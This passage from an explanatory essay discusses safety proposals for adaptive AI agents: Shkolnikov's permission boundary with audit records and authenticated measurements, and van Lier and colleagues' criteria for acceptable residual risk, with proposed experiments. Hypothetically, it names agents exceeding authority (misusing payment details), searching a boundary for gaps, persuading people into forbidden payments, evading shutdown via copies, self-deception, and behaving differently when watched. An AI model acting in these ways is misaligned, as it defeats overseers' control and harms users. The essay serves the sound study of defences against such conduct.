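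### A boundary around the drive

Another remedy lets the agent's drive adapt but limits what the agent can do. Shkolnikov proposes such a limit for the "artificial id", the untested design that pairs an adaptive drive with a language model. The limit would persist from one task to the next because the drive and the agent's memories would too.

Under this boundary, a separate system would decide whether each action the agent attempts is within the authority its user gave it. Another system would record which agent acted, under whose authority and with which tool. The drive could change what the agent tries to do, but could not expand the agent's permissions, issue it new credentials or erase the records. For example, a robot might have a user's payment details for ordering cleaning supplies. A stronger drive to stay charged should not let the robot use those details to buy a second battery.

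Shkolnikov also wants to protect the information that shapes the drive. An attacker who could falsify the results the agent sees from its actions might gradually change what it pursues without giving it a command. Authenticated measurements could help against both this attack and the delusion box, where the agent deceives itself.

The proposal is sensible because even a simple drive could do great harm through a capable language model and its tools. The main difficulty is writing fixed rules that identify dangerous actions. A rule against unauthorised payments is easy to check, but a series of permitted messages might persuade a person to make the same payment. The boundary also has to stop copies of the agent, since shutting down one copy may leave others running.

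The Petri-dish experiment supports only a small part of this case. It demonstrated two of the nine risks Shkolnikov lists: selecting an unintended strategy and changing behaviour during operation. Shkolnikov regards a third, the erosion of constraints through adaptation, as implied. The other six, including exceeding authority and incomplete shutdown, remain untested, as does the boundary.

Researchers could test the boundary by putting an adaptive agent in a world where breaking a rule would help it persist. They would need to count blocked attempts as well as successful violations. If blocked attempts became more frequent or more varied as the agent adapted, the drive would be leading the agent to search for gaps, and safety would depend on the boundary having none. If attempts became rare and stayed rare in new tasks, the boundary would be shaping what the agent pursued as well as blocking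 its actions.

### How much misalignment is acceptable?

Van Lier and colleagues doubt that any method will completely align an open-ended robot, because people disagree about values and about who should choose them, values change over time, and no one knows how to encode all their exceptions. They therefore ask when the risk remaining after all reasonable precautions is acceptable, and set three conditions: credible limits on the possible harm, a public justification for imposing the risk on the people who bear it, and a way to revise the assessment as circumstances change.

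Managing the risks of agents with intrinsic signals has been compared to building a playground. Children will sometimes fall, but designers can limit the height of the equipment and soften the ground. A low probability of harm is not enough, because rare accidents may be catastrophic or may always injure the same vulnerable group.

Van Lier and colleagues also point out that people live safely with animals that do not share human values. A dog's behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but its body, training and surroundings limit what it can do. The researchers want robots to be unpredictable only within similarly clear limits. Developers would first test the robot and check that its appearance does not suggest abilities it lacks. Experts would then choose suitable places for it. An organisation such as a museum would introduce it gradually and establish which learned behaviours were permissible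 before private users could have one.

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, likewise argues that an AI does not need human-like motives to be safe, but must follow instructions safely in the situations that count. This approach would fail if an AI behaved well in tests but differently when the stakes were high. Van Lier and colleagues rely more on people's ability to anticipate what a robot can do and to stop it, which would fail if a robot learned a dangerous skill that nobody had foreseen.

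The comparison with animals works best for a robot whose body limits what it can affect. Unlike a dog, a software agent might be able to copy itself or take control of equipment in another building. Van Lier and colleagues leave open whether their framework can apply to language-model systems. Even for robots, the approach requires that the agent learn slowly enough for people to notice a new risk and intervene, and that any harm it does in the meantime be small or reversible.

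A gradual trial in a museum could test the central assumption. Before the robot arrived, experts would list the incidents they expected and rate how serious each might be. Observers who had not seen the list would then record what happened as the robot learned. Comparing it with a second robot of the same type, with learning switched off, would show which incidents came from learning. The most revealing result would be the severity of the incidents missing from the list. If these were mostly minor and staff could stop them easily, wider use would be reasonable. If learning caused even a few serious unlisted incidents, the organisation would have to restrict what the robot could learn before letting it into more rooms.
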